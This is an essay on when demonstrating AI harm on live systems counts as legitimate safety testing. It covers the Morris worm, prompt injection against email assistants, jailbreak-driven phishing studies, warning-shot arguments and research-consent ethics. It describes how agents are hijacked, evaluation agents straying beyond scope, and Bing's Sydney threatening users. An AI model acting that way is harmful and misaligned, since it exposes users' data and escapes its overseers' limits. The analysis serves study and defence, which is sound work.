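# When is demonstrating an AI harm in the wild a legitimate safety exercise?

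## What a live demonstration of AI harm is

A live demonstration of AI harm, also called a demonstration "in the wild", shows an AI system causing harm on working systems or to real people instead of in a closed test environment. People who do this usually say they want to warn someone, such as a vendor that has dismissed a report or a public that doubts the danger is real. A working example is hard to dispute, but it can also look exactly like an attack.

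Suppose two people each discover that a popular email assistant, an AI program that reads and sends mail for its user, acts on instructions hidden in incoming mail. Each sends a stranger who uses it an email containing invisible instructions, and the assistant replies with the stranger's tax return. One publishes a write-up and calls it research, while the vendor calls the other an attacker and phones the police. Since they did the same thing, any difference between them must lie in whether anyone needed the demonstration, who had agreed to it, how small they kept it, and whom they told. There may also be no difference, in which case both are attackers.

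Disputes over what to call such testing have reached the courts. When The New York Times sued OpenAI, the company tried to get the suit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking, according to a 2024 post from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from computer security, and AI researchers have stretched some of them. The email assistant can supply the examples.

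A flaw is any property of an AI system that can lead to harm, whether or not it is a security vulnerability. Examples include the assistant's tendency to act on hidden text and a tendency to give its user dangerous medical advice. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common system for reporting flaws, uses the word about as broadly and reserves "incident" for a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. A proof of concept is the smallest action that shows a flaw is real. For example, getting the assistant to forward one blank page from the tester's own account proves the flaw as well as getting it to forward a stranger's tax return.

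Red teaming means attacking a system in order to find its flaws. In security, the term implies that the system's owner has agreed, as when the assistant's vendor hires a firm to attack it. AI researchers often drop that condition. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to outsiders who may not have the company's explicit consent. The security sense is more useful for judging a demonstration, because the looser sense ignores whether the owner gave permission.

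Authorization is permission from whoever controls a system to access or test it. A vendor gives it to a testing firm by signing the firm's contract. Consent is a person's agreement to what happens to them or their data, and the vendor cannot give it for them. If the firm opens a customer's inbox without asking her, it has the vendor's authorization but not her consent. A third party is anyone affected by a test who neither runs it nor owns the system, which includes the customer and everyone who has written to her. The scope of a test is the set of systems, people, methods and times it may involve. For example, a test might be limited to two specific accounts, use only hidden text, and end by Friday at five.

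Testers act in good faith if they test solely to find or fix a flaw and do so in a manner designed to avoid harm. Someone who sincerely wants an AI assistant fixed but tries an attack on a hospital's mail server meets only the first condition. A safe harbor is an organization's promise not to take action against testers who keep to stated conditions. For instance, a vendor might pledge not to sue or suspend anyone who attacks only accounts they own.

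In coordinated disclosure, the tester reports the flaw privately after the demonstration to those who can fix it, then waits an agreed time, say ninety days, before publishing. Debriefing means telling people after a study what the researchers did to them and why, for example that the odd invoice in last week's mail was part of the study.

### A ladder of exposure

Live demonstrations differ most in how many people they expose who never agreed to take part. The email trick can sit at any of five levels:

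1. **A closed test environment.** A tester plants the hidden text in a fake inbox, full of invented letters, on a machine with no outside connection.
2. **One's own account on a live product.** She opens two accounts with the real service and attacks one from the other.
3. **A live product with consenting volunteers.** Twenty people sign a form and let her send the trick message to their real inboxes.
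4. **A live system whose owner agreed but whose users did not.** The vendor invites her to try the attack on a thousand customers without telling them.
5. **Strangers who know nothing.** She sends the message to addresses that she found on the web.

On the second rung, the tester may break the vendor's terms of service, but she risks only her own mailbox. The big change comes at the fourth rung, where the test begins to expose people to a risk they did not accept. This is still red teaming in the strict sense, so the owner's signed approval is not enough to determine whether a test was acceptable.

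Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues observe that researchers prefer to test deployed systems, since those have millions of users and pose immediate risks. A test can also reach the outside world without anyone deciding that it should, as happened much earlier in computer security. In one AI case, an agent under evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interacted with outside GitHub users, whom AISI then had to notify.

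### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, onto the Internet. The network then linked some 60,000 machines, mostly at universities, laboratories and military sites. According to the appeals court in *United States v. Morris* (Second Circuit, 1991), he wanted to demonstrate how poor the security on these networks was. The Spectator's *Hacking for adventure* (1990) reported that Morris gave the same explanation himself. According to the FBI's retrospective, a friend of his told a newspaper that the worm was a harmless experiment that had spread because of a programming error.

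Morris did make an error. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check whether a machine already held a copy. He wanted one copy per machine, because several would slow the computer down and reveal the worm, so the worm was designed to move on if the reply was yes. But Morris worried that administrators would fake that reply to protect their machines, so he had the worm install itself anyway on every seventh yes. He also counted on restarts, which removed the worm and which most machines went through every week or two. A machine that gets one check a day gains about one surplus copy between weekly restarts, which is harmless. A machine that gets a hundred checks a day gains about a hundred, and each new copy sends out checks of its own.

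The first reports came in at nine that evening, and by early morning the worm was on thousands of machines, or nearly that many. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Most sites were clean by Friday evening, two days after the release.

Nobody knows exactly how many computers the worm infected or the full cost. *Computer Security*, a report for the US General Accounting Office (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), traced the often-repeated figure of 6,000 infected computers to an estimate that a tenth of the machines at MIT had caught the worm, which the press then extended to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who queried users estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 computers were infected and that losses were between $100,000 and $10 million. The lower loss figure must be too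 low, since two government laboratories alone reported combined losses of $172,500, nearly all of it in staff time and lost computing. The worm destroyed no files, though experts told Hoy and colleagues that a slightly altered version could have erased them.

Morris was the first person charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US law against computer break-ins (Los Angeles Times, 1989). A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, he argued that he had never meant to stop anyone from using a computer. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorized access, but not that he intended the damage.

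A Cornell commission thought Morris's stated purpose hardly excused him. Meredith (1989) reported in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* that the commission found "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences and pointed out that experts already knew the operating system was full of holes. The worm did some good, since agencies set up emergency response centers after it, but the commission dismissed greater public awareness as an accidental by-product and compared this defense to excusing burglary because it makes householders careful. However, the commission found it hard to blame Morris for keeping quiet about the security holes he knew of, since computer scientists then disagreed about whether to report such holes at all.

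His design choices are better evidence of his intent than his explanation. He launched the worm from MIT to hide that it came from Cornell, made the code hard to read, and built in a defense against attempts to remove it. He needed none of that if he only wanted to demonstrate a security flaw. Good faith concerns both purpose and manner, and even on the most charitable reading of his motives, he met only the requirement for purpose.

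### How an AI flaw differs from a software bug

Morris exploited ordinary bugs. Security researchers have since developed norms for testing and disclosure based on bugs of that kind, but AI flaws differ from ordinary bugs in four ways that matter to anyone who wants to demonstrate one.

Harm from an AI system often falls directly on a person. The worm's victims lost working hours, but when a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, or a cloned voice talks a pensioner out of her savings, an administrator can't undo the damage by restarting a machine. Companies' reporting rules often don't cover these harms. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 AI vendors and compared their policies with 320 recorded incidents. Most of the incidents concerned content safety, but of the policies that addressed AI risks, only 45% accepted reports of harmful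 output and 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its own safeguards. A researcher who finds such a problem may have no one who is obliged to listen, which is one reason people turn to public demonstrations.

Some AI flaws have no harmless proof of concept. A tester can prove that a software bug allows a break-in by opening a blank file on the victim's machine. But if an image generator produces sexual images of children, even the smallest proof is illegal material, and a good motive may be no defense. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems and found that only one gave reporters any guidance on such material.

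A demonstration may also expose a flaw that can't be patched. In 1988, programmers at Berkeley had posted repairs for the holes in the mail and user-lookup programs by late on the day after the release. The email assistant's flaw, which specialists call prompt injection, looks much harder to fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares it with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C concludes that developers can reduce the risk of prompt injection but may never remove it.

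Partial fixes help to a point. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation describes testing a model from October 2024 that resisted known attacks well. When red teamers wrote new attacks for that model, the success rate of the best attack rose from 11% to 81%. A tester who agrees not to publish until the problem is fixed may therefore wait indefinitely for a complete fix.

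The same flaw can exist in many vendors' models at once. In a public competition described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and every model was hijacked at least once. Success rates differed sharply between models, but some attacks worked on several of them, and an attack that beat a strong model was especially likely to beat weaker ones. A demonstration against one company's product can therefore show attackers how to exploit the products of competitors who haven't been warned. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centers that would pass each report on to everyone affected. For now, whoever finds a flaw has to contact each company separately, and 36% of the vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues had no channel for reports.

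Finally, an AI system can respond differently to identical requests. A bug like the one in the mail program gives the same result under the same conditions, so the vendor can learn nearly everything from one success. When CAISI tried five hijacking tasks once each, the average success rate was 57%; with 25 attempts at each, it was 80%. One success shows that a harm is possible but gives little indication of how common it is, and one failure is weak evidence of safety. Measuring the rate takes repeated attempts, and on the upper rungs of the ladder each attempt exposes somebody again. Variation also makes it harder to keep a test within its scope, because agents may stray only occasionally. In the AISI evaluations they did so in 10 of 122 runs, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported. Such behavior is hard to predict because nobody wrote it line by line, and Morris misjudged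 one number even in a program he had written himself.

### The questions to answer, in order

The first question about any demonstration, planned or already carried out, is whether a test on a lower rung would show the same thing. If it would, the other questions hardly matter, because there is no reason to expose anyone.

The next question is who the test could affect and which of them have consented. Security researchers have had guidance on this since the Menlo Report of 2012, a statement of ethical principles for computer research. Consent comes before permission, meaning the system owner's authorization, because a tester with a signed contract is easily tempted to stop asking about everyone else. Without the owner's permission, a tester may face legal penalties even if they intend no damage, as Morris's case shows.

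He got the limits most wrong. These cover the scope of the test, what keeps the test within that scope, and who can stop it if the estimates are off. Disclosure comes last, but the tester needs to plan from the start who will hear about the flaw, how soon, and in how much detail, and who will tell the people the tester tried it on.

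## Deciding whether a contained test would show the same thing

A live demonstration is necessary only if a less exposed test could not give the same finding. To check this, the planner has to write the finding down before choosing a method. "At least one in twenty retired people will click on a scam email that this chatbot wrote" is a better finding to write down than "AI scams are dangerous", because it specifies a group, an action and a number, while the second is so vague that almost any stunt would seem to support it. The planner then starts with the least exposed test and moves to a more exposed one only when they can say what the current test would fail to show.

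It also helps to name who needs the finding and what they would do with it. The email assistant's vendor, for example, would use it to fix the product, and a test between two of the tester's own accounts is enough for that. Anyone judging a demonstration afterwards can check which of its conclusions would still follow if everything involving strangers were removed from the write-up. If they all would, there was no reason to involve the strangers.

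### What live conditions add

Live systems have defenses that a laboratory copy lacks, such as spam filters and fraud checks. Testers can usually try an attack against these defenses without involving anyone else, because the defenses protect the testers' own accounts too. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues wanted an ordinary spam email to compare with emails written by AI. They first tested old spam on themselves. Many email programs blocked it, so they toned the message down until every program they tried let it through.

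Some defenses respond only to volume. A filter might pass ten copies of a message and block the next thousand, which a tester with two accounts would never discover. The need to test at that volume justifies asking the mail provider for a thousand dummy inboxes, but not writing to a thousand real people.

A closed test without people can't measure how many pensioners will click on a link. But the test can use people who have agreed to take part, and they can provide more information than strangers because a researcher can question them afterwards. In the 2024 study, 41 of the 101 participants neither clicked nor claimed their reward within a week, so some of them may never have opened the email. A tester who writes to strangers has the same uncertainty and even less information to resolve it.

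A test under live conditions can also disprove a vendor's denial, but how much exposure it requires depends on the denial. If the vendor says hidden text cannot make the assistant forward a file, one successful attack between the tester's own accounts, on the default settings, is enough. If it says users would notice, a test with a few volunteers can show otherwise. If it says no criminal does this in practice, the evidence would come from fraud reports and the vendor's own logs, because a researcher's attack, at any level of exposure, does not show what criminals do.

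### How many people a number needs

Sometimes the finding is a rate, and then it is tempting to think that more people are always better. Suppose someone wants to know how often an AI-written scam succeeds, and the true answer is about one time in ten. Any sample will miss the true rate by a little, depending on who happens to be in it. The 95% margin of error measures how much: if the tester repeated the whole test many times, about 95 in every 100 results would land within that distance of the truth. For a success rate *p* in a random sample of *n* people, it is approximately

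margin = 1.96 × √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

With *p* = 0.1, the top of the fraction is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, whose square root is 0.3. The margin is therefore 0.588 divided by the square root of *n*. For 100 people that is 0.0588, or 5.9 percentage points.

| People tested | 95% margin | Likely range | People fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 points | 4.1% to 15.9% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 8.1% to 11.9% | 100 |
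| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 9.4% to 10.6% | 1,000 |

Because *n* is under a square root, testing a hundred times as many people makes the estimate only ten times as precise. Going from 100 people to 10,000 exposes another 9,900 to the scam and fools about 990 of them, while narrowing the estimate from "between 4% and 16%" to "about 10%". A vendor that would fix the problem given the second estimate would very likely fix it given the first, since a scam that fools even 4% of the people who receive it is serious.

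Larger samples help researchers detect small differences. To distinguish a scam that fools 10% of people from one that fools 12%, with the customary 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher needs about 3,800 people per scam. This is a reason to recruit more volunteers rather than run the test in the wild, because the required sample size is the same either way.

The formula also accounts only for random sampling error. If the sample differs systematically from the population, adding people makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Volunteers may well be warier or more trusting than average, and ten thousand addresses gathered from the web aren't a random sample either.

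### What volunteers have already shown

Phishing means tricking people into clicking a harmful link or giving away private information, usually by email. Spear phishing tailors the message to its target. Phishing is a good test case because a tester could easily try it on strangers, but researchers have repeatedly studied it without doing so.

For the 2024 study, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation, and split them at random into four groups. In the group that received ordinary spam, 12% clicked the link. In the group that received an email written by human experts, 54% did. A third group received emails that an AI tool wrote and sent by itself after searching the web for information about each person, and 54% clicked. In the last group, a human could correct the tool's work, and 56% clicked.

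They expected a large difference between groups and calculated in advance that they needed 100 to 125 people. This was enough for their main finding. With about 25 people in a group, the margin on a result of 54% is roughly 20 points, so the tailored emails clearly beat the spam. The claim that AI performed on par with human experts is less certain, because a study of this size could easily miss a real gap of 20 points. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a new one for each person. A bigger study could settle the matter without using unwitting participants.

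A university board that reviews research on human subjects examined the plan before recruitment began. However, participants gave only partial consent. They knew they would receive targeted emails based on their background, but the researchers described these as marketing and did not mention tracking clicks. Heiding and colleagues considered this deception necessary because a warning would have made people suspicious. They debriefed everyone afterwards and gave them advice on avoiding phishing. Even so, the study may have affected people who had not signed up, because in 4% of cases the tool built a profile from the wrong person's information.

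Reuters ran a similar test in 2025 with Fred Heiding, who had led the earlier one. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes its two parts. In the first, the researchers sent 240 requests for scam messages to six leading models. Nobody outside the experiment received a message, and this part was enough to show that safeguards were weak. Claude and GPT-5 complied least often, while each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with at least one approach.

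The second part tested whether the emails worked on people. According to the Reuters report, which Carrier Management (2025) reprinted, reporters generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. The 108 volunteers came from a seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in northern California. They consented to a "behavioral study on emails", and Harvard's Committee on the Use of Human Subjects approved the plan. Each volunteer received one to three emails. Anyone who clicked immediately saw a page that explained the study, and nobody lost money or gave away bank details.

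Twelve of the 108 clicked, or 11%. By the formula, the margin is 5.9 points, so the underlying rate was probably between 5% and 17%. The report also cites the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' test emails fooled their employees 5.8% of the time. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 11% counts people, most of whom received more than one email, while Proofpoint's figure counts emails. Counted per email, the chatbots succeeded 12 times in 268, or 4.5%.

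The test also can't rank the chatbots, as noted in Carrier Management's reprint. Nobody clicked on any of the 40 emails from DeepSeek or the 33 from ChatGPT. The simple formula gives a margin of error of zero here, which wrongly implies that the true rates are known exactly. Heiding and Lermen use the Wilson interval, which works better for small counts. By that method, the true rates could be as high as about 9% for DeepSeek and 10% for ChatGPT, similar to the 9% observed for Meta AI, whose emails drew the most clicks.

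The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several messages within a few days, which probably made them more careful. Using strangers would have removed that bias, but a longer wait between signing up and the first email would also have reduced it. Neither change would have removed the opposite bias, which came from choosing the most persuasive emails. The click rate also doesn't measure how many people would go on to hand over their savings. To find that out, a tester would have to take the experiment much further with strangers than any volunteer study went.

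The only fix the Reuters report describes came from a test that exposed nobody to a phishing email. A reporter asked Google's Gemini for a phishing email aimed at senior citizens, and Gemini wrote one and advised sending it on weekdays between nine and three. The volunteers received none of Gemini's emails, because there were too few people to test a sixth chatbot. Reuters told Google what Gemini had done, and Google retrained it.

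The models in the 2024 and 2025 studies are now old, and it may be reasonable to repeat the tests on new ones. But anyone who proposes to send AI-written scams to unwitting strangers has to explain what they would learn that they couldn't learn from another hundred volunteers.

### The argument for causing harm on purpose

Some people want to demonstrate an AI harm in the wild because they aim to frighten the public into acting, not to learn anything. A "warning shot" is a small AI disaster that alarms people enough to prevent a larger one. Most people who use the phrase expect such disasters to happen by themselves, but a few would arrange one. The forum post *Vaccination against ASI* (artificial superintelligence) proposes releasing an AI with orders to kill as many people as possible. It predicts that humanity would win after destruction on the scale of the Second World War, and would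 be more careful afterwards. Commenters compared the plan to a villain's. The idea has attracted enough attention that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote a paper called *Against Purposeful Artificial Intelligence Failures*.

There is a more serious argument nearby. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2025), imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling in the end. If she falls now, she breaks a few bones, whereas a fall from higher up could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk. These three philosophers suggest that work on AI safety may be the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

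1. AI will at some point fail disastrously.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, because they postpone it.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

It follows that we should not make AI safer. The argument does not apply to every precaution. For example, sterilizing a scalpel is fine because a clean scalpel does not later become more dangerous.

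An optimist can reject the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard depends on fallible people and near-perfect reliability is extremely hard to reach, while doing damage takes no precision. An optimist could also propose limiting the harm when safeguards fail, but they think this gets harder as the possible damage grows.

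I find a third reply, which they discuss themselves, the most damaging.

Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times deadlier, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Judging a policy by the first disaster that happens under it is therefore a mistake if the later ones will happen anyway. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village, but answer that later AI disasters are not certain, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself.

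Cappelen and colleagues write about withholding chalk from the climber and do not recommend pushing her off at four feet. They present their argument as a puzzle that forces people to say which premise they reject. Someone who cares only about expected outcomes may see little difference between letting her fall early and pushing her, but would still have to show that the early fall would end the climbing. Cappelen and colleagues offer little support for that claim, since they doubt that people can learn from AI failures fast enough to keep up. In a footnote, they consider the possibility that a mild first failure would change nothing while a severe one would end all climbing. They think this is naive but admit that they have no decisive answer to it.

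Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and Its Discontents*, describe a related argument by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that preventing small accidents may keep the public complacent and so make a ban on dangerous AI research less likely. On this view, it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to campaign for a ban. Staging an accident would go further than this proposal.

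The case for staging a real harm is most persuasive when the harm is small. An activist might use AI to scam a thousand pensioners, refund them all, and call a press conference. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite. A law that prevented 1% of a year's losses would save about $49 million. If the stunt did $1 million worth of harm in distress and wasted time, its expected savings would exceed that harm if it raised the chance of such a law by a little over two percentage points.

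The two points must come on top of whatever a contained demonstration would achieve. Reuters reported its volunteers' clicks without scamming anyone, so the activist needs some reason to think that legislators who ignored those volunteers would respond to victims. By making this calculation, the activist also assumes the right to cause the pensioners distress without asking them.

Sterri and Skjelbred raise a similar moral objection to using accidents. They doubt that it is permissible to greatly increase the risk of serious harm for a goal that may never be achieved and may not be necessary. Their objection carries some weight because their own plan also accepts harm. They would let AI put people out of work quickly enough to provoke a labor revolt against it, which they admit is ethically dubious too. They still consider the deliberate use of accidents closer to terrorism.

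### Whether a staged harm would change minds

Suppose the activist could answer the moral objection. The plan would still fail if people drew the wrong lesson from the harm, or none.

The essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so anyone who already doubts the danger can call the event a minor bug. Early failures also tend to look clumsy or funny. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users. People knew it could not carry out its threats, so they made jokes and songs about it, and Microsoft patched it. Similarly, industrial accidents often follow a series of small faults that did no harm and that everyone got used to.

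Gwern's account explains well why near misses get dismissed, but it goes too far if it means that nobody ever learns from a small failure. Google, for example, retrained Gemini because of an email that reached no one. An advocate of staged harm could also reply that Gwern has only explained why the harm must be real. But a staged harm is easier to dismiss than an accident in one respect, because a person obviously caused it. If an AI killed because its creator ordered it to, the public would mainly learn to fear the creator. Gwern expects people to dismiss even a menacing chatbot if someone had to prompt it carefully to make it menacing.

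*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes much the same point about bioterrorism. If a terrorist used AI to make a weapon, AI companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they should hurry to build a better defense. People interpret a disaster with the ideas they already have. Someone who has never heard why AI might be dangerous may see a bank failure or a software fault, and the public may have moved on by the time investigators find the true cause. Anyone who wants a disaster to change policy has to explain the danger beforehand, which they can do without causing a disaster.

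There is little direct evidence that staged harms change policy. US agencies set up emergency response centers after the Morris worm, which makes it one of the better examples, but Morris did not intend the damage. Regulators also moved quickly after the fake Biden robocall of 2024, which its organizer called a warning. Neither case shows whether a harmless demonstration would have achieved as much.

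Evidence from unstaged disasters is mixed. The supplement's best case of learning is Apollo 1, the 1967 spacecraft fire that killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable causes, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Its main counterexample is COVID. Experts had long worried about leaks from laboratories that make viruses more dangerous, and many thought a leak might have started the pandemic, yet in August 2025 such research was still largely unrestricted around the world. After the September 11 attacks, the US did act, but it overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks and which some officials had already wanted to overthrow.

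The supplement uses these cases to argue for halting advanced AI now, so they are hardly a fair sample. Still, the Iraq example fits the view of many political scientists that sudden shocks give an opening to whoever has a plan ready. The activist with the thousand pensioners can't be sure whose plan that will be, since legislators might regulate chatbots or might make it a crime to test them.

Another problem is controlling the size of the harm. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that a useful accident has to be alarming enough to make people act but not so bad that the damage is beyond repair. *Vaccination against ASI* assumes that whoever engineers a catastrophe can control how much damage it does. Morris could not control the damage from a program he had written himself, even though it was only meant to copy itself quietly.

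Finally, the activist has to decide whether to admit to the staging. Sterri and Skjelbred observe that it is hard to campaign convincingly on an accident you did nothing to prevent, and it would be much harder if you had caused it. If the activist confesses at the press conference, the public can blame the activist and stop worrying about AI. If the activist keeps quiet, the pensioners never learn who did this to them or why, and the police spend their time looking for a criminal gang that doesn't exist.

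## Working out who is affected and whose consent is needed

An activist who scams a thousand pensioners to demonstrate an AI harm affects far more than a thousand people. The pensioners' children spend evenings on the phone to the banks, bank staff freeze accounts, and police open files. A planner who thinks only about the targets will miss most of the people affected, so deciding whose consent to seek starts with a list of everyone the test could affect.

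*The Menlo Report* (2012), by David Dittrich, Erin Kenneally and colleagues, gives computer researchers a procedure for working out who is affected and whose consent is needed. It came out of sixteen months of meetings, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. It adapts the 1979 Belmont Report, the basis for US rules on medical and behavioral research, to research on computers and networks.

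The group wrote it because computer researchers often did not realize that they were experimenting on people. US rules define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information, or obtains data by intervening in their life or interacting with them. Someone who studies malicious software may feel that she is only studying a program, even though it is running on a stranger's laptop. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues proposed asking more broadly whether the research could harm a human being, whether or not that person is its subject.

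The report offers non-binding guidance and proposes no way to enforce it, although some of the rules it explains are binding on researchers with US federal funding.

### Listing everyone

The first step is to go through seven groups of stakeholders, the people and organizations with something to gain or lose. Suppose the email assistant's vendor has invited a tester to try the hidden-text attack on a thousand customers without the customers' knowledge.

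| Group | In the email test | What the tester should consider |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | The tester and her firm | She wants a striking result, so someone else should check her estimate of the risk |
| People studied, bystanders and users | The customers, and everyone who has written to them | Strangers may read their private mail |
| Malicious actors | Scammers who read the write-up | They can copy the attack |
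| Network and platform owners | The vendor and the customers' mail providers | They may lose customers and have to deal with complaints |
| Law enforcement | Police who take a customer's report | They may investigate a crime that was only a test |
| Other government bodies | A town council that uses the assistant | The test may disrupt its work |
| Society | Anyone who relies on email | People may trust email less, or researchers less |

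Bystanders are the easiest people to miss. A customer's inbox may hold her sister's medical news and her accountant's letters about other people's money. Even if the customer consents, her sister and her accountant have not consented.

### Applying the four principles

The first principle, respect for persons, mostly concerns consent. The researcher has to tell people what the study involves and what could go wrong, in language a thirteen-year-old could follow. They have to understand it and be free to refuse, or to leave later, without losing anything. The vendor therefore couldn't offer a faster assistant to customers who join the test or a slower one to those who don't. Consent to one study does not carry over to another.

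*The Menlo Report* allows a looser form of consent than the definition used so far. If a researcher can't practicably ask each user and the risk is minimal, a network or platform owner may sometimes consent on the users' behalf, as parents do for a child. The comparison is weak because a parent is supposed to want what is best for the child, whereas a vendor wants a secure product and few complaints. The vendor's agreement may help show that a low-risk test is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of what the customers would have chosen.

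Beneficence, the second principle, means assessing the benefits and harms for everyone on the list, reducing the harms, and preparing for those that happen anyway. Only benefits to society count, so the tester can't include a boost to her own career.

The third principle, justice, means that a researcher should not choose people because they are easy to reach, or leave one group to bear the risks while another gets the benefits. Reuters had a good reason to test phishing emails on older volunteers, because it wanted to know whether such emails would fool older people. A tester who chose pensioners merely to get a higher click rate would not have that justification.

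The last principle, respect for law and public interest, requires the researcher to find out which laws, contracts and terms of use apply, to be open about methods and results, and to answer for what she does. The report allows her to break a rule in some cases where laws conflict with each other or with the public interest, but she should have an ethical justification and be prepared to accept the consequences, which is hard to do if she stays anonymous.

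A companion volume, Dittrich, Bailey and Kenneally's *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (2013), illustrates the principles with real and invented cases. The main report also has a short example, in which a researcher runs live malicious software on her own machine to watch how criminals control it. Even behind several layers of protection, the software might escape and infect someone else's computer. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues don't forbid the experiment. They would have her weigh the risk of an escape against the value of understanding the software, bearing in mind that users already put up with crashes and infections. They would also have her prepare for an escape, for instance by listing service providers who could reach the affected users when she can't.

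Someone who wants to demonstrate an AI harm could misuse the comparison with everyday risk by arguing that one more scam email makes no difference to people who receive them every day. The researcher in the example is trying to prevent the infection, whereas this tester sends the scam on purpose. Crimes committed by other people are a poor baseline for deciding what she may do to the same victims.

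### When research ethics allows a study without consent

In the US, an ethics board known as an institutional review board has to review federally funded research on people. The boards follow a set of regulations called the Common Rule. As *The Menlo Report* listed them in 2012, a board could waive or alter consent only if four conditions held:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the people studied.
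2. The waiver will not harm their rights or welfare.
3. The researchers could not practicably do the research without the waiver.
4. Whenever appropriate, the researchers will give people more information afterwards.

Regulators have since revised the Common Rule, so anyone applying for a waiver should check the current text. All four conditions have to hold, and none concerns the importance of the finding, so a researcher can't make up for a serious risk by promising a valuable result.

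Minimal risk means roughly the risk people run in ordinary life. The third condition causes more trouble because "could not practicably" can mean two things. In the report's examples, the researcher can't reach the people affected, such as the millions of users whose traffic crosses a main internet link or the owners of hundreds of thousands of hijacked home computers. Researchers who want to deceive people could usually ask them easily, but anyone who knew about the deception would behave differently. That can be a legitimate reason to hide a study's purpose, and boards do approve deception, but it is wrong to hide the purpose out of worry that people would say no.

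Debriefing is meant to repair some of the damage. Boards often require it as a condition of waiving consent, and require researchers to destroy people's data on request. After a deception, debriefing may also restore some trust in researchers. But studies of criminals often go ahead without consent or debriefing, and a phishing researcher may argue that telling victims about the deception would harm them more than the deception did. Boards should be wary of that argument, because skipping the debriefing also spares the researcher complaints.

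Many of the people who might demonstrate an AI harm, such as journalists, hobbyists and companies experimenting with their own money, generally don't need a board's approval under the Common Rule. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* describes how Facebook drew criticism in 2014 for secretly altering thousands of users' newsfeeds to see how their friends' posts affected their moods. Reuters had a university board's approval for its phishing test, but it also had a university researcher as a partner.

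The people affected face the same risks no matter who runs the test. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues hoped that researchers whom the boards don't oversee would regulate themselves by the same principles. A hobbyist could at least write down how the plan meets each of the four conditions and show this to someone who has nothing to gain from the result.

### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

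Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich used AI to argue with strangers on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI content.

The team described its method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The team randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the language models saw only the post. In the personalized treatment, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's past contributions and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third treatment used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the system wrote sixteen replies, and a model chose the best in a knockout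 tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

Counts of the comments vary. The draft covers 1,061 posts. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* put the number of comments at more than 1,700. The archive that the moderators later released contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, according to Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*

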